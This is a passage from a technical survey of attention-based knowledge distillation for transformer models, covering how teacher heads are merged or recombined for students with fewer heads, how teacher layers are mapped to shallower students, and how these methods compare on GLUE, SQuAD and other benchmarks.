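Averaging loses more than the division of labour between heads, because each head passes on different information. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that which tokens a head draws on is separable from what it moves. Let $C_i = V_iW_i^O$ be the values of head $i$ after its slice of the output projection. The layer's attention output is $\sum_i A_iC_i$. If every head used the average map instead, the output would be $\bar{A}\sum_i C_i$.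 The difference between the two is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{h} A_iC_i - \bar{A}\sum_{i=1}^{h} C_i = \sum_{i=1}^{h}\left(A_i - \bar{A}\right)\left(C_i - \bar{C}\right)$$

where $\bar{C}$ is the average of the $C_i$. The difference vanishes if all the heads have the same map, or if they all move the same information. Otherwise it vanishes only if the terms happen to cancel.

In the two-head example, suppose "birds", "eat" and "seeds" have the numbers 1, 2 and 3. Each head computes the attention-weighted average of these numbers, and the first head's result is the first component of the output and the second head's is the second. The teacher's output for "seeds" is (3, 2), which identifies both the token and its predecessor. With the average map, both heads produce 2.5, so the output is (2.5, 2.5). If the text is "birds seeds eat", the teacher's output for the last token changes to (2, 3), but the average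 map still gives (2.5, 2.5) because it doesn't preserve the order of the last two words.

A student with only one head can't fix this by learning better values, because its output for the last token is the average of the two tokens' values, whatever their order. A full transformer has other ways to recover the order, since BERT's hidden states include position information and each layer adds a token's own hidden state back to the attention output. But the attention loss doesn't help the student learn to use them.

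### Squeezing several heads into one

Bing, Li and Liang (2025), in *Optimizing Knowledge Distillation in Transformers*, take what the heads move into account when merging their maps. Their method, Squeezing-Heads Distillation, reduces the teacher's maps to the student's number of heads and then matches them one to one. To merge two teacher heads, they look for a single map $\tilde{A}$ that makes this error as small as possible:

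$$E = \left\|\tilde{A}(C_1 + C_2) - (A_1C_1 + A_2C_2)\right\|^2$$

If $\tilde{A}$ could be any matrix, it could reproduce the two heads' joint output exactly on a long enough text. But it might contain negative weights, and it would no longer describe where tokens attend. Restricting each row to non-negative weights that sum to one fixes this, but Bing and colleagues put the cost of solving either version at the sixth power of the text length. They therefore consider only mixtures of the two original maps:

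$$\tilde{A} = \alpha A_1 + (1-\alpha)A_2$$

Only the number $\alpha$ remains to be found. With $D = A_1 - A_2$, setting the derivative of $E$ to zero gives

$$\alpha = \frac{\langle D(C_1+C_2),\, DC_1\rangle}{\|D(C_1+C_2)\|^2}$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying corresponding entries and adding up the products. (The published derivation has a wrong subscript in one term, which this formula corrects.) $DC_1$ is the change in the first head's output when it switches from the second head's map to its own, so a head gets more weight if its output depends more on having the right map.

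In the two-head example, the heads are equally sensitive, so $\alpha = 0.5$ and the merged map is the average. The squared error is 1, compared with a total squared output of 20. If the first head's output were three times as large, $\alpha$ would be 0.9. The error would then be 1.8, compared with 5 for an even average. But the student would learn a map with only a tenth of its weight on the previous-token pattern, so even the best mixture can be a poor substitute for two heads.

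Bing and colleagues recompute $\alpha$ for every text and layer. They say it often falls between 0 and 1. Outside that range, the merged map can have negative weights, for which KL divergence is undefined. Repeating the merge reduces the teacher's heads to any smaller number, so going from 25 heads to 16 takes nine merges. Their loss is the KL divergence between the merged teacher maps and the student maps in every student layer, usually with a temperature above 1 to flatten the attention distributions. They add this loss to an existing distillation loss.

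Merging makes the attention map a more informed target, but the student still learns only the map from this loss. The teacher's values only help to choose $\alpha$, so the loss does not train the student's values to suit the merged map. Even if the student matched the merged maps perfectly, other losses would still be needed to make it match the teacher's function.

### What the squeezed maps add

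In the clearest language-model comparison, the teacher is GPT2-XL, an older text-generating model with 25 heads per layer, and the student has 340 million parameters and 16 heads per layer. The baseline is MiniLLM, which distils the teacher's outputs and is not a version of MiniLM. Each score measures word overlap with reference answers, averaged over five runs.

| Loss added to MiniLLM | DollyEval | Average of five test sets |
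|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 23.3 |
| Features, with a learned conversion matrix | 25.8 | 23.5 |
| Relations between features | 25.9 | 23.1 |
| Maps merged evenly ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 25.5 | 23.4 |
| Maps merged with computed $\alpha$ | 26.2 | 23.9 |
| Computed $\alpha$, most similar heads paired first | 26.3 | 24.0 |

Most of the gain comes from computing $\alpha$. Merging heads with equal weights adds only 0.1 points to the average score, while merging them with computed weights adds 0.6. This is some evidence against simple averaging, although GoiBERT averages whole layers and the equal-weight merge here combines only some of the heads. Adding the merged maps gives small but fairly consistent gains. Across three sizes of GPT-2 student and five test sets, it raised 12 of the 15 scores, left two unchanged and lowered one, with an average gain of 0.4 points. With a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA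 teacher that has 40 heads and a 7-billion-parameter student that has 32, it raised all five scores by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

Bing and colleagues ran a cleaner test on an image classifier, which they trained with no other distillation loss. Merging the teacher's six heads into three to match the student's raised the student's ImageNet accuracy from 74.43% to 75.38%, which suggests that merged attention maps can work as a training signal on their own.

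On image generation, the benefit depends heavily on the settings. Distilling outputs alone gave an FID of 38.73 (lower is better), and adding merged maps with a temperature of 2 gave 36.95. With the same loss weight but a temperature of 1, the score was 38.64, which is almost no gain. A larger loss weight at that temperature gave 39.39, worse than using no attention loss. Bing and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as not very sensitive to such choices. Squared error between the maps gave 38.04, worse than KL divergence.

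### How redundant are the heads?

Bing and colleagues justify merging heads by arguing that the heads in a layer largely duplicate one another, which would make merging harmless. Their own evidence is a figure in which the attention maps of three randomly chosen heads from one layer of GPT2-XL look alike on a random example. They also cite experiments in which researchers removed many heads from trained models with little loss in performance.

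*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews studies that remove heads and reports that 70–90% of BERT's heads can be removed with minimal loss, but that a few are critical. In one six-layer model, removing any one of 17 of the 48 heads caused a substantial drop in performance. A removable head may still have an attention map quite unlike its neighbour's, and merging it with a critical head would then blur a map the model needs.

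Similar attention maps can also come from heads that do very little. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that most heads in Gemma-3-4B, a small language model from Google, attend mainly to the first token or the current token, and suggests that both patterns contribute little new information. A random sample of heads from such a model would probably look redundant even if the heads without these patterns all differed from one another.

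Head redundancy also varies between models. *ProxyAttn* (2025) speeds up attention on long texts by using a few heads to estimate where the others will attend. One head could stand in for all 32 in a Llama model, but a Qwen model needed about four. These estimates only have to identify the important parts of a text, so they can be much less precise than a copied attention map.

Bing and colleagues' own results are evidence against strong redundancy among heads. When they trained the image generator on the maps of randomly selected teacher heads instead of merged ones, FID rose to 40.03, which was worse than with no attention loss. If the heads were interchangeable, random selection should have done about as well as merging. The result suggests that the heads differ and that merging keeps some information that random selection discards.

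The reverse problem is that one job may be spread over several heads. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) finds this in small transformers trained on artificial sequences whose correct computation is known, and also finds that one head can take part in several computations. The expected structure may appear only when the heads' outputs are summed, with their values and output projections included. A student could reproduce such a layer's function with a different number of heads and quite different attention maps, but a loss on merged maps would penalise it for the different maps.

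### Recombining queries and keys

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Long-window Anchoring in Vision-Language Model Distillation*, combine heads before computing attention. They wanted a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text to cope with as many images at once as its 32-billion-parameter relative. For student head $i$, the targets are weighted sums over the teacher's $h$ heads:

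$$Q_i^{\mathrm{stu}} \approx \sum_{j=1}^{h} w_{ij}\,Q_j^{\mathrm{tea}}, \qquad K_i^{\mathrm{stu}} \approx \sum_{j=1}^{h} w_{ij}\,K_j^{\mathrm{tea}}$$

The loss is the squared error of both approximations. Queries and keys share the weights $w_{ij}$, which are trained along with the student. The method therefore works for any number of heads, as long as teacher and student heads have the same width.

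These targets don't produce a weighted sum of the teacher's attention scores. Multiplying the combined queries by the combined keys gives, apart from the usual divisor,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{h}\sum_{k=1}^{h} w_{ij}w_{ik}\,Q_j^{\mathrm{tea}}K_k^{\mathrm{tea}\top}$$

The terms with $j = k$ are the teacher's own scores. The others multiply one head's queries by another head's keys, which the teacher never does, and their values depend on each head's arbitrary choice of coordinates. Suppose two teacher heads each have a query of (1, 0) and a key of (1, 0) for some pair of tokens. With weights of one half, the combined score is 1. Rotating the second head's query and key to (0, 1) leaves its own score at 1, so the teacher behaves as before, but the combined score falls to 0.5.

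The method thus assumes that useful student queries and keys are linear mixtures of the teacher's. There is good evidence for a similar relationship between heads within a single model. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that two to five other heads, usually in the same layer, are often enough to reconstruct a head's queries, keys or values. Reconstructions from five heads explained about 76% of the variance in keys on web text. Replacing keys with reconstructions did much less harm than replacing values, so heads seem to have less in common in their values than in their keys. But those heads trained together, while Zhou and colleagues' teacher and student trained separately, so their coordinates may not agree.

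Zhou and colleagues trained on sets of two to 20 images and tested with yes/no questions about objects in sets of up to 150. Their ablation covers sets of up to 100, and the scores are accuracies:

| Number of images | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 7B student | 80.2 | 68.5 | 62.2 | 57.2 | 54.7 | 51.1 |
| Trained without the head loss | 87.7 | 78.5 | 72.6 | 69.5 | 64.6 | 61.5 |
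| Trained with all losses | 92.8 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 74.1 | 67.0 | 63.4 |

Soft targets and ordinary fine-tuning produce most of the improvement. The head loss adds 4.6 to 7.9 points on sets of up to 20 images, but only 2.4 points with 50 and 1.9 with 100. The method was meant to transfer long-range attention, so one would expect larger gains with more images. Zhou and colleagues report average relative gains on long inputs of 24.5% with the head loss and 18.1% without it, but the first figure includes the 150-image test, which the ablation omits. Each set size has 100 test questions, so a two-point difference is only about two questions.

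A 3-billion-parameter student provides better evidence that the head loss helps on long inputs. This student couldn't use soft targets because its vocabulary differed in size from the teacher's. With 150 images, it scored 41.7 before fine-tuning, 42.2 after fine-tuning alone, and 50.2 after fine-tuning with the head loss. However, the fine-tuning baseline trained only small added matrices (LoRA), so the head loss may not be the only reason for the difference.

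Zhou and colleagues also looked for signs of the teacher's attention in the 7B student. Before distillation, the key activations in the student's last layer fell from 0.8 to below 0.2 as the number of images grew. After distillation, they stayed between 0.5 and 0.8, similar to those of teacher heads that respond to distant tokens. This similarity is only between keys. For the attention patterns to match, the queries would also have to select the same tokens.

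## Choosing which teacher layers to match when depths differ

Most students are shallower than their teachers because removing layers makes a model faster. In timings by Wang and colleagues, BERT-base took 93.1 seconds to process a set of texts, and a six-layer model of the same width took 46.9. The layer mapping for a shallower student can be written as a function $g$, so that student layer $m$ imitates teacher layer $g(m)$. For a four-layer student of BERT-base, which has 12 layers, the main options are:

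| Mapping | Targets for student layers 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|
| Uniform | teacher layers 3, 6, 9 and 12 |
| Top | teacher layers 9, 10, 11 and 12 |
| Bottom | teacher layers 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| Last layer only | none, none, none and 12 |
| One chosen layer | none, none, none and, for example, 10 |
| Learned | a weighted combination of teacher layers for each |

*GoiBERT* has a mild version of the problem. Its smaller student has 10 layers, and they imitate 10 of the teacher's 12 in order.

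### Uniform, top or bottom

Jiao and colleagues trained the four-layer TinyBERT with each of the first three mappings:

| Mapping | CoLA | MRPC | MNLI, same | MNLI, different | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50.8 | 85.8 | 82.8 | 82.9 | 75.6 |
| Top | 35.9 | 83.6 | 81.7 | 82.3 | 70.9 |
| Bottom | 38.5 | 84.6 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 71.3 |

The uniform mapping does best on every dataset, but most of its lead in the average comes from CoLA, where it is ahead by 14.9 and 12.3 points, compared with 0.6 to 2.2 points elsewhere. This student's CoLA score drops easily, so the large gap doesn't necessarily mean that grammatical knowledge is located at particular depths.

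It also can't come from copying the heads that first made attention look worth copying. The best heads Clark and colleagues found are in layers 5 and 8, which all three mappings skip, although heads in the matched layers may do some of the same work.

The bottom mapping is the easiest to fit, which makes its low scores informative. Student layer $m$ computes its attention from the output of student layer $m-1$, which the hidden-state loss trains to match teacher layer $g(m-1)$. The teacher computes the target attention from the output of its own layer $g(m)-1$. The student's queries and keys must therefore make up for

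$$g(m) - 1 - g(m-1)$$

layers of the teacher's processing, with $g(0) = 0$ for the embeddings. This number is 0 for every layer in the bottom mapping and 2 for every layer in the uniform one. In the top mapping it is 8 for the first layer and 0 for the rest. If ease of imitation decided the outcome, the bottom mapping would win. But its student gets no internal targets from the teacher's upper eight layers and learns about them only through the output probabilities.

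Jiao and colleagues used each mapping for both attention scores and hidden states, so the test doesn't separate their effects. The uniform mapping might help mainly because of the hidden states.

### Matching only the last layer

MiniLM drops the targets for the lower layers. To test this choice, Wang and colleagues trained other students with the same attention-map and value-relation losses applied to every student layer, using TinyBERT's uniform mapping. All the students had a hidden size of 384, and each score is the average of four fine-tuning runs.

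| Student | Layers matched | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers | Last only | 72.4 | 82.2 | 91.0 | 81.9 |
| 6 layers | All, uniform | 71.6 | 81.8 | 90.6 | 81.3 |
| 4 layers | Last only | 69.4 | 80.3 | 90.2 | 80.0 |
| 4 layers | All, uniform | 67.6 | 79.9 | 89.6 | 79.0 |
| 3 layers | Last only | 66.2 | 78.8 | 89.3 | 78.1 |
| 3 layers | All, uniform | 64.8 | 77.7 | 88.6 | 77.0 |

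Matching only the last layer gives better results than the uniform mapping in all nine comparisons. The uniform mapping also matches the student's last layer to the teacher's, so the two students in each comparison differ only in the extra targets for the lower layers, and those targets made the students worse. This is the cleanest evidence on layer mapping for attention, because no hidden-state loss is involved.

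Dilution of the last layer's loss may be one reason for the drop in scores, but it doesn't explain why the six-layer student dropped the least, by 0.6 points compared with 1.0 and 1.1 for the shallower students. If every layer's loss has equal weight, the last layer provides one sixth of the total in a six-layer student and one third in a three-layer student, so dilution alone should hurt the six-layer student most.

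A better explanation is that intermediate targets force the student to divide the work among its layers as the teacher does. Each student layer must then do the work of two teacher layers in the six-layer student, three in the four-layer student and four in the three-layer student. The more work each layer has to compress, the more the intermediate targets hurt the student. With a target only at the end, training can divide the work in whatever way is most effective. The differences between student sizes are small, however, and Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

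### Reducing width and depth separately

When the student has at most half the teacher's layers and half its width, MiniLM adds a teacher assistant, a model of intermediate size with the teacher's depth and the student's width. Wang and colleagues distil BERT-base, with 12 layers and width 768, into an assistant with 12 layers and width 384, which they then distil into the final student. The idea of a teacher assistant comes from Mirzadeh and collaborators.

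| Student | Average without assistant | Average with assistant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers | 81.9 | 82.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 layers | 80.0 | 80.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 layers | 78.1 | 78.6 | 0.5 |

All nine individual scores rise, by 0.2 to 0.7 points, and the three-layer student has the largest gain, on SQuAD. These gains are smaller than those from matching only the last layer, and they require a second distillation run. Wang and colleagues don't report results for a student trained with the same extra computation but no assistant.

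With the assistant, the three-layer student still learns from a 12-layer model, so a more gradual reduction in depth can't explain its gain. But the assistant's heads are as narrow as the student's, so the rank limit on narrow heads no longer prevents the student from matching its immediate teacher exactly. The assistant's attention may also be easier to imitate because it comes from a smaller model.

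### Which layer to copy in a larger teacher

If only one teacher layer supplies the target, it doesn't have to be the last. For MiniLMv2, Wang and colleagues trained six-layer students on different layers of several teachers, always matching the student's last layer. The last layer worked best for BERT-base. In teachers with 24 layers, an earlier layer did better:

| Teacher | Best layer |
|---|---|
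| BERT-base | 12 of 12 |
| BERT-large | 21 of 24 |
| BERT-large, whole-word masking | 21 of 24 |
| RoBERTa-large | 19 of 24 |
| XLM-R-large | 19 of 24 |

Matching an upper-middle teacher layer instead of the last one also helps with MiniLM's original loss, so the benefit isn't specific to relations among queries and among keys. With the whole-word-masking version of BERT-large as the teacher and a 12-layer student, the change added 1.2 points on SQuAD, 0.5 on MNLI and 0.3 on SST-2, which raised the average from 85.0 to 85.7.

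Choosing the best of several layers by development score slightly overstates that layer's advantage. But both versions of BERT-large had the same best layer, and RoBERTa-large and its multilingual relative XLM-R-large shared a different one, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Since all four teachers have 24 layers, the difference also suggests that the best layer depends on how the teacher was trained.

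Wang and colleagues don't explain why the top layers of large teachers are worse targets. Perhaps those layers mostly convert hidden states back into predictions of masked words, which the student never has to make during distillation. But BERT-base's last layer was the best target even though it also does this conversion. A 12-layer model may be less able to devote whole layers to it.

### Learned mappings

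Trying every layer is expensive, and a fixed mapping ignores most of the teacher. Passban, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *ALP-KD*, addressed both problems by giving each student layer a mixture of all the teacher's layers as its target. Let $h_j^{\mathrm{stu}}$ and $h_k^{\mathrm{tea}}$ be the hidden states of the classification token in student layer $j$ and teacher layer $k$. The target $c_j$ is

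$$c_j = \sum_k \alpha_{jk}\, h_k^{\mathrm{tea}}, \qquad \alpha_{jk} = \frac{\exp(h_j^{\mathrm{stu}} \cdot h_k^{\mathrm{tea}})}{\sum_{r}\exp(h_j^{\mathrm{stu}} \cdot h_{r}^{\mathrm{tea}})}$$

and the loss is the squared error between $h_j^{\mathrm{stu}}$ and $c_j$. Passban and colleagues call this an attention mechanism, but it attends to layers rather than tokens. The method doesn't match the teacher's own attention at all.

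Four-layer students averaged 76.02 on eight GLUE tasks with soft targets alone, 76.44 with a fixed mapping and 77.01 with ALP-KD. For two-layer students, Passban and colleagues also compared three very different targets for the first layer:

| Target for the student's first layer | GLUE average |
|---|---|
| None, soft targets only | 66.23 |
| Teacher layer 1 | 66.10 |
| Teacher layer 6 | 65.94 |
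| Teacher layer 12 | 66.28 |
| Mixture of all layers | 67.08 |

Matching layer 1, 6 or 12 alone is no better than matching no layer, so the choice among them hardly matters here. The mixture does better, but most of its lead over layer 12 comes from CoLA and RTE, and its 2.2-point lead on RTE amounts to six of the 277 development examples.

The weights $\alpha_{jk}$ are also larger for teacher layers whose hidden states already have a large dot product with the student's, so the target moves towards the layers the student already resembles, regardless of how useful they are.

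*BERT-EMD* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2020) applies a learned mapping to attention as well as hidden states. It treats layer matching as a transport problem in which each of the 12 teacher layers has a supply of 1/12 and each layer of a four-layer student has a demand of 1/4. The distance $d_{jk}$ between teacher layer $k$ and student layer $j$ is the mean squared error between their attention. The algorithm finds the flows $f_{jk}$ that meet every demand while minimizing $\sum_{j,k} f_{jk} d_{jk}$, and this minimum (the earth mover's distance) is the attention loss. *BERT-EMD* defines the hidden-state loss in the same way.

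Since total supply equals total demand, every teacher layer has to send out its full supply, and each student layer starts with the equivalent of three teacher layers as its target. This has a simple consequence for what the student learns. Let $S_j$ be student layer $j$'s attention, and let $T_k$ be teacher layer $k$'s. For fixed flows,

$$\sum_k f_{jk}\,\|S_j - T_k\|^2 = F_j\,\|S_j - \bar{T}_j\|^2 + \text{constant}, \qquad \bar{T}_j = \frac{1}{F_j}\sum_k f_{jk}T_k$$

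where $F_j$ is the total flow into the student layer. The student layer therefore learns the weighted average of several teacher layers' attention. It averages head 5 of one layer with head 5 of another, although these heads have nothing in common except their storage position. Averaging across depth can therefore blur attention patterns even more than averaging the heads within a layer.

Li and colleagues also adjust each layer's supply and demand during training, giving more weight to layers that are easy to match, though these layers are not necessarily useful. In *CompoDistill* (2025), which distils attention in models that process images and text, matching groups of layers worked better than pairing each student layer with the closest available teacher layer.

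The learned flows still improve the scores. The middle row below keeps connections between all layers but replaces the transport problem with plain squared error. The scores come from the GLUE test sets. STS-B is the task of rating how similar two sentences are in meaning.

| Four-layer student | MNLI | QQP | RTE | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT, uniform mapping | 81.2 | 68.9 | 63.9 | 80.4 |
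| Many-to-many, plain squared error | 80.7 | 67.7 | 64.1 | 80.7 |
| Many-to-many, learned flows | 82.1 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 82.3 |

None of these students used TinyBERT's augmented data. If the plain version weights all pairs of layers equally, every student layer has the same attention target, the average over all 12 teacher layers. Surprisingly, such a crude target comes within 1.2 points of the uniform mapping on every task and slightly beats it on two. One reason may be that the internal losses matter less here. Li and colleagues gave them at most a hundredth of the weight of the prediction loss, whereas TinyBERT weights its losses equally.

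In their plots of the flows, most of the flow on MNLI followed TinyBERT's uniform mapping, while on RTE each student layer drew on teacher layers at all depths. They conclude that different tasks need different layers. But their students started from TinyBERT's published general model, whose layers had already been trained to imitate teacher layers 3, 6, 9 and 12, so the MNLI pattern may come from the starting weights.

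More recent work also weights layers automatically. *Improving Reasoning Capabilities in Small Models through Mixture-of-Layers Distillation with Stepwise Attention* (2026) combines all layers' attention to key tokens and weights the teacher's layers by their gradients.

### Matching the layers in reverse

*Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation* (Yu, Wen and Mou, 2025) argues that the choice of layers barely matters. It compares four mappings. Forward matching uses evenly spaced teacher layers in order, and reverse matching pairs the student's lower layers with the teacher's upper ones. Random matching shuffles the evenly spaced layers, and all-to-one matching pairs every student layer with the teacher's middle layer. A fifth student learned only from the teacher's output probabilities.

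The teachers were BERT-base for four GLUE tasks, BART-large for DART (turning structured data into sentences) and T5-base for translating English into Romanian. The students had three layers for the GLUE tasks, and three encoder and three decoder layers for the two text-generation tasks. Some students started from random weights and others from copied teacher layers. DART and translation scores are BLEU, and GLUE scores are accuracy.

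| Start | Mapping | MNLI | SST-2 | DART | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 63.2 | 81.1 | 38.8 | 8.0 |
| Random | Forward | 72.5 | 85.1 | 32.6 | 18.1 |
| Random | Reverse | 69.3 | 83.3 | 33.1 | 17.2 |
| Random | All-to-one | 74.0 | 85.4 | 33.9 | 17.2 |
| Random | Shuffled | 71.2 | 82.9 | 32.7 | 16.7 |
| Copied | None | 77.4 | 88.7 | 46.3 | 22.4 |
| Copied | Forward | 79.7 | 92.3 | 47.9 | 22.7 |
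| Copied | Reverse | 79.2 | 89.6 | 48.5 | 21.6 |
| Copied | All-to-one | 79.4 | 91.4 | 47.1 | 21.9 |
| Copied | Shuffled | 79.3 | 90.7 | 48.2 | 22.0 |

The claim holds up best for students that start from random weights. Even reverse matching raises MNLI accuracy by 6.1 points and more than doubles the translation score. On DART, however, every mapping lowers the score by about 5 or 6 points, which Yu and colleagues suspect is due to overfitting. The four mappings still score within 1.3 points of one another on DART, so the choice of layers makes little difference there even though matching hurts.

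With copied weights, matching helps less and the order matters more. On SST-2, forward matching added 3.6 points and reverse matching only 0.9. In translation, forward matching added 0.3 points, and all the other mappings did worse than no matching. The order also accounted for nearly all the benefit in a deeper, six-layer student, which scored 82.1 on MNLI without matching, 83.5 with forward matching and between 82.1 and 82.3 with the other mappings. Nine-layer students gained almost nothing from any mapping.

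The experiments also leave out CoLA, where scores differed most between TinyBERT's layer mappings. Yu and colleagues chose GLUE tasks with large training sets because these give more stable results. They exclude CoLA when they cite TinyBERT's test as showing differences of only one or two points.

To explain why the mappings perform similarly, they looked at the directions in which different targets pull the student. Let $s$ be a student layer's hidden state, and let $t_1$ and $t_2$ be the hidden states of two teacher layers. The angle $\theta$ between the two targets, as seen from the student, satisfies

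$$\cos\theta = \frac{(t_1 - s)\cdot(t_2 - s)}{\|t_1 - s\|\,\|t_2 - s\|}$$

If the cosine is positive, a small step towards $t_1$ also brings the student closer to $t_2$. For example, with $s = (0, 0)$, $t_1 = (3, 1)$ and $t_2 = (1, 3)$, the cosine is 0.6. Moving a tenth of the way to $t_1$ reduces the squared distance to $t_2$ from 10 to 8.9. Yu and colleagues measured these angles on MNLI and translation and found mostly positive cosines, so matching any teacher layer moves the student in roughly the same direction.

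This explains why a student far from its targets benefits from any of them, but it is less helpful for explaining what happens to a student that is already close. In the example, the two targets pull a student at the midpoint (2, 2) in exactly opposite directions. Copied weights may put a student nearer to that situation, which would fit with order mattering more in those results.

*DistillLens* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a different target, the predictions that can be read off from intermediate layers. Matching five layers improved on the baseline whether they were the first five, the last five or spread through the model, but spreading them out worked best.

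### Does the same hold for attention?

Yu and colleagues matched only hidden states, so their results don't directly contradict MiniLM's. Attention may also behave differently. Each layer adds to the hidden states it receives, so neighbouring layers' hidden states tend to be similar, but it computes its attention maps from its own queries and keys rather than adding to the previous layer's maps.

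The angle calculation can be repeated for attention. Suppose an untrained student spreads its attention evenly over $n$ tokens, and let $p$ and $q$ be the attention distributions of two teacher heads from different layers. With KL divergence, the pull on the student's scores is the teacher's weights minus the student's. The dot product of the two pulls is

$$\left(p - \tfrac{1}{n}\right)\cdot\left(q - \tfrac{1}{n}\right) = p\cdot q - \tfrac{1}{n}$$

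where $1/n$ is subtracted from every weight. If the two heads attend to entirely different tokens, $p \cdot q$ is zero and the pulls don't help each other. In a 128-token text where each head puts all its weight on one token, and the tokens differ, the cosine is −0.008. If both heads instead put half their weight on the separator and the other half on different single tokens, the cosine is 0.49.

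Many heads in BERT's middle layers attend heavily to the separator, so different layers could also pull a student's attention in a similar direction. But most of that shared attention would have little effect on BERT's predictions. The choice of layer could matter much more for specific patterns, such as linking a verb to its object. This is a prediction, since Yu and colleagues did not measure angles between attention maps.

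### Attention structure and depth

The results of Jiao and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues fit a single ranking, in which matching the last layer alone works best, followed by the uniform mapping and then the top and bottom mappings. No single experiment has tested the whole ranking, since Jiao and colleagues never tried the last layer alone and Wang and colleagues left out the top and bottom mappings. TinyBERT's hidden-state loss might also change the ranking.

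The best layer to match also depends on which other losses train the student. MiniLM has no other loss, so it must apply its attention loss to the student's last layer. A loss on layer 3 of a six-layer student would leave layers 4 to 6 untrained. In *Shallow-π* (2026), which compresses models that control robots, the student starts with copies of the teacher's bottom layers and also learns from the teacher's outputs. *Shallow-π* matches attention at one middle layer, on the grounds that the early layers already agree with the teacher's and the output losses train the last ones.

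These results suggest that useful attention patterns do not require a fixed number of preceding layers. A three-layer MiniLM student improves by imitating relations from its teacher's layer 12, but does worse when its first two layers must also match the teacher's layers 4 and 8. Relative depth is therefore a poor guide to what a student's lower layers should do. The choice of teacher layer still matters, since taking the target from a layer below BERT-large's last one produced a 0.7-point gain.

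Instead of pairing layers by depth, *Circuit Distillation* (2025) pairs individual student and teacher heads that have similar effects on their models when silenced. A student head can therefore learn from a teacher head at any depth.

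## Attention matching compared with other ways to train a small model

A student model that imitates its teacher's attention can also score well because of its size, its starting weights or the amount of text it trains on. To measure how much attention matching contributes, researchers have to compare it with other ways of training a model of the same size.

### Seven models side by side

In the MiniLMv2 paper, Wang and colleagues compared BERT-base with six models, each with 66 million parameters, six layers and BERT-base's width of 768. Turc and collaborators trained the small BERT only to predict masked words, without a teacher. The truncated BERT is BERT-base without its top six layers. TinyBERT was tested without its task-specific stage. The averages cover SQuAD 2.0 and seven GLUE tasks.

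| Model | Main training signal | Average | CoLA | Average without CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Word prediction | 81.5 | 58.9 | 84.8 |
| MiniLMv2 | Query, key and value relations | 81.0 | 52.5 | 85.1 |
| MiniLM | Attention maps and value relations | 80.4 | 49.2 | 84.9 |
| TinyBERT | Attention scores and hidden states | 79.1 | 42.8 | 84.3 |
| Small BERT | Word prediction | 79.1 | 53.5 | 82.8 |
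| DistilBERT | Soft targets | 77.6 | 51.3 | 81.3 |
| Truncated BERT | Nothing new | 76.2 | 41.4 | 81.2 |

The small BERT is the most useful baseline because it shows how well six layers perform without a teacher. MiniLMv2 beats it by 1.9 points, which closes about four fifths of the small BERT's gap to BERT-base. TinyBERT only ties with the small BERT because it scores lower on CoLA, the grammar task. Without CoLA, TinyBERT leads the small BERT by 1.5 points, and MiniLM and MiniLMv2 score slightly higher than BERT-base. MiniLMv2's advantage over BERT-base comes from two small tasks, RTE and MRPC, and it trails by 0.2 to 0.9 points on the other five.

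DistilBERT scores lower than the small BERT, so distillation does not always beat ordinary pretraining. On tasks other than CoLA, DistilBERT also scores only slightly higher than the truncated BERT, which had no further pretraining.

These comparisons are weaker than they look because the models trained on different amounts of text. TinyBERT trained only on Wikipedia, while MiniLM and MiniLMv2 also trained on books. MiniLMv2 trained for as many steps as MiniLM but used batches of 256 texts instead of 1,024. It therefore beat MiniLM by 0.6 points with a quarter of the training examples, which makes its lead more impressive. Wang and colleagues don't report how much training the small BERT received, so some of its deficit may come from shorter training.

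DistilBERT's scores also differ between papers. Its average on the same eight tasks is 75.2 in the MiniLM paper and 77.6 in the MiniLMv2 paper. Both papers credit the GLUE scores to Sanh and colleagues, who probably updated their results in between. DistilBERT's CoLA score rose from 43.6 to 51.3, which turns MiniLM's reported 5.6-point lead on that task into a 2.1-point deficit.

### The same data for every student

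Wang and colleagues ran a more controlled test for MiniLM, with BERT-base as the teacher and students with a hidden size of 384. Each student was trained on either the teacher's output probabilities for masked words, TinyBERT's losses or MiniLM's losses, using the same data and hyperparameters. The table below also includes MiniLM students trained only on the attention maps in the teacher's last layer, without value relations. Scores are averages over SQuAD 2.0, MNLI and SST-2.

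| Student | Outputs | TinyBERT's losses | Attention maps only | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers | 79.1 | 81.1 | 80.6 | 81.9 |
| 4 layers | 77.3 | 78.1 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 3 layers | 74.4 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 78.1 |

MiniLM beats output imitation by 2.7 to 3.7 points, with the largest difference on SQuAD, at 4.1 to 6.3 points. Matching attention maps alone also beats output imitation, by 1.3 to 2.4 points, even though it leaves much of the student's last layer untrained during distillation. These results are good evidence that attention can be a better training signal than output probabilities for a small student that starts from random weights.

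More than half of MiniLM's lead over TinyBERT comes from matching only the last layer, judging by students that used MiniLM's losses to match every layer. Matching only the last layer accounts for 0.6 points of the 0.8-point lead with six-layer students, 1.0 of 1.9 with four-layer students and 1.1 of 1.6 with three-layer students.

The test has two weaknesses. It doesn't include students of these sizes trained without a teacher, so it can't show how much distillation itself adds. Output imitation might also need more training than the other methods. Udagawa and colleagues found that a six-layer, 384-wide student learning from outputs alone needed 49 hours on 30 graphics processors to perform acceptably. When the student had first learned from the teacher's hidden states, 10.5 hours of output training gave better scores.

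### Attention losses and starting weights

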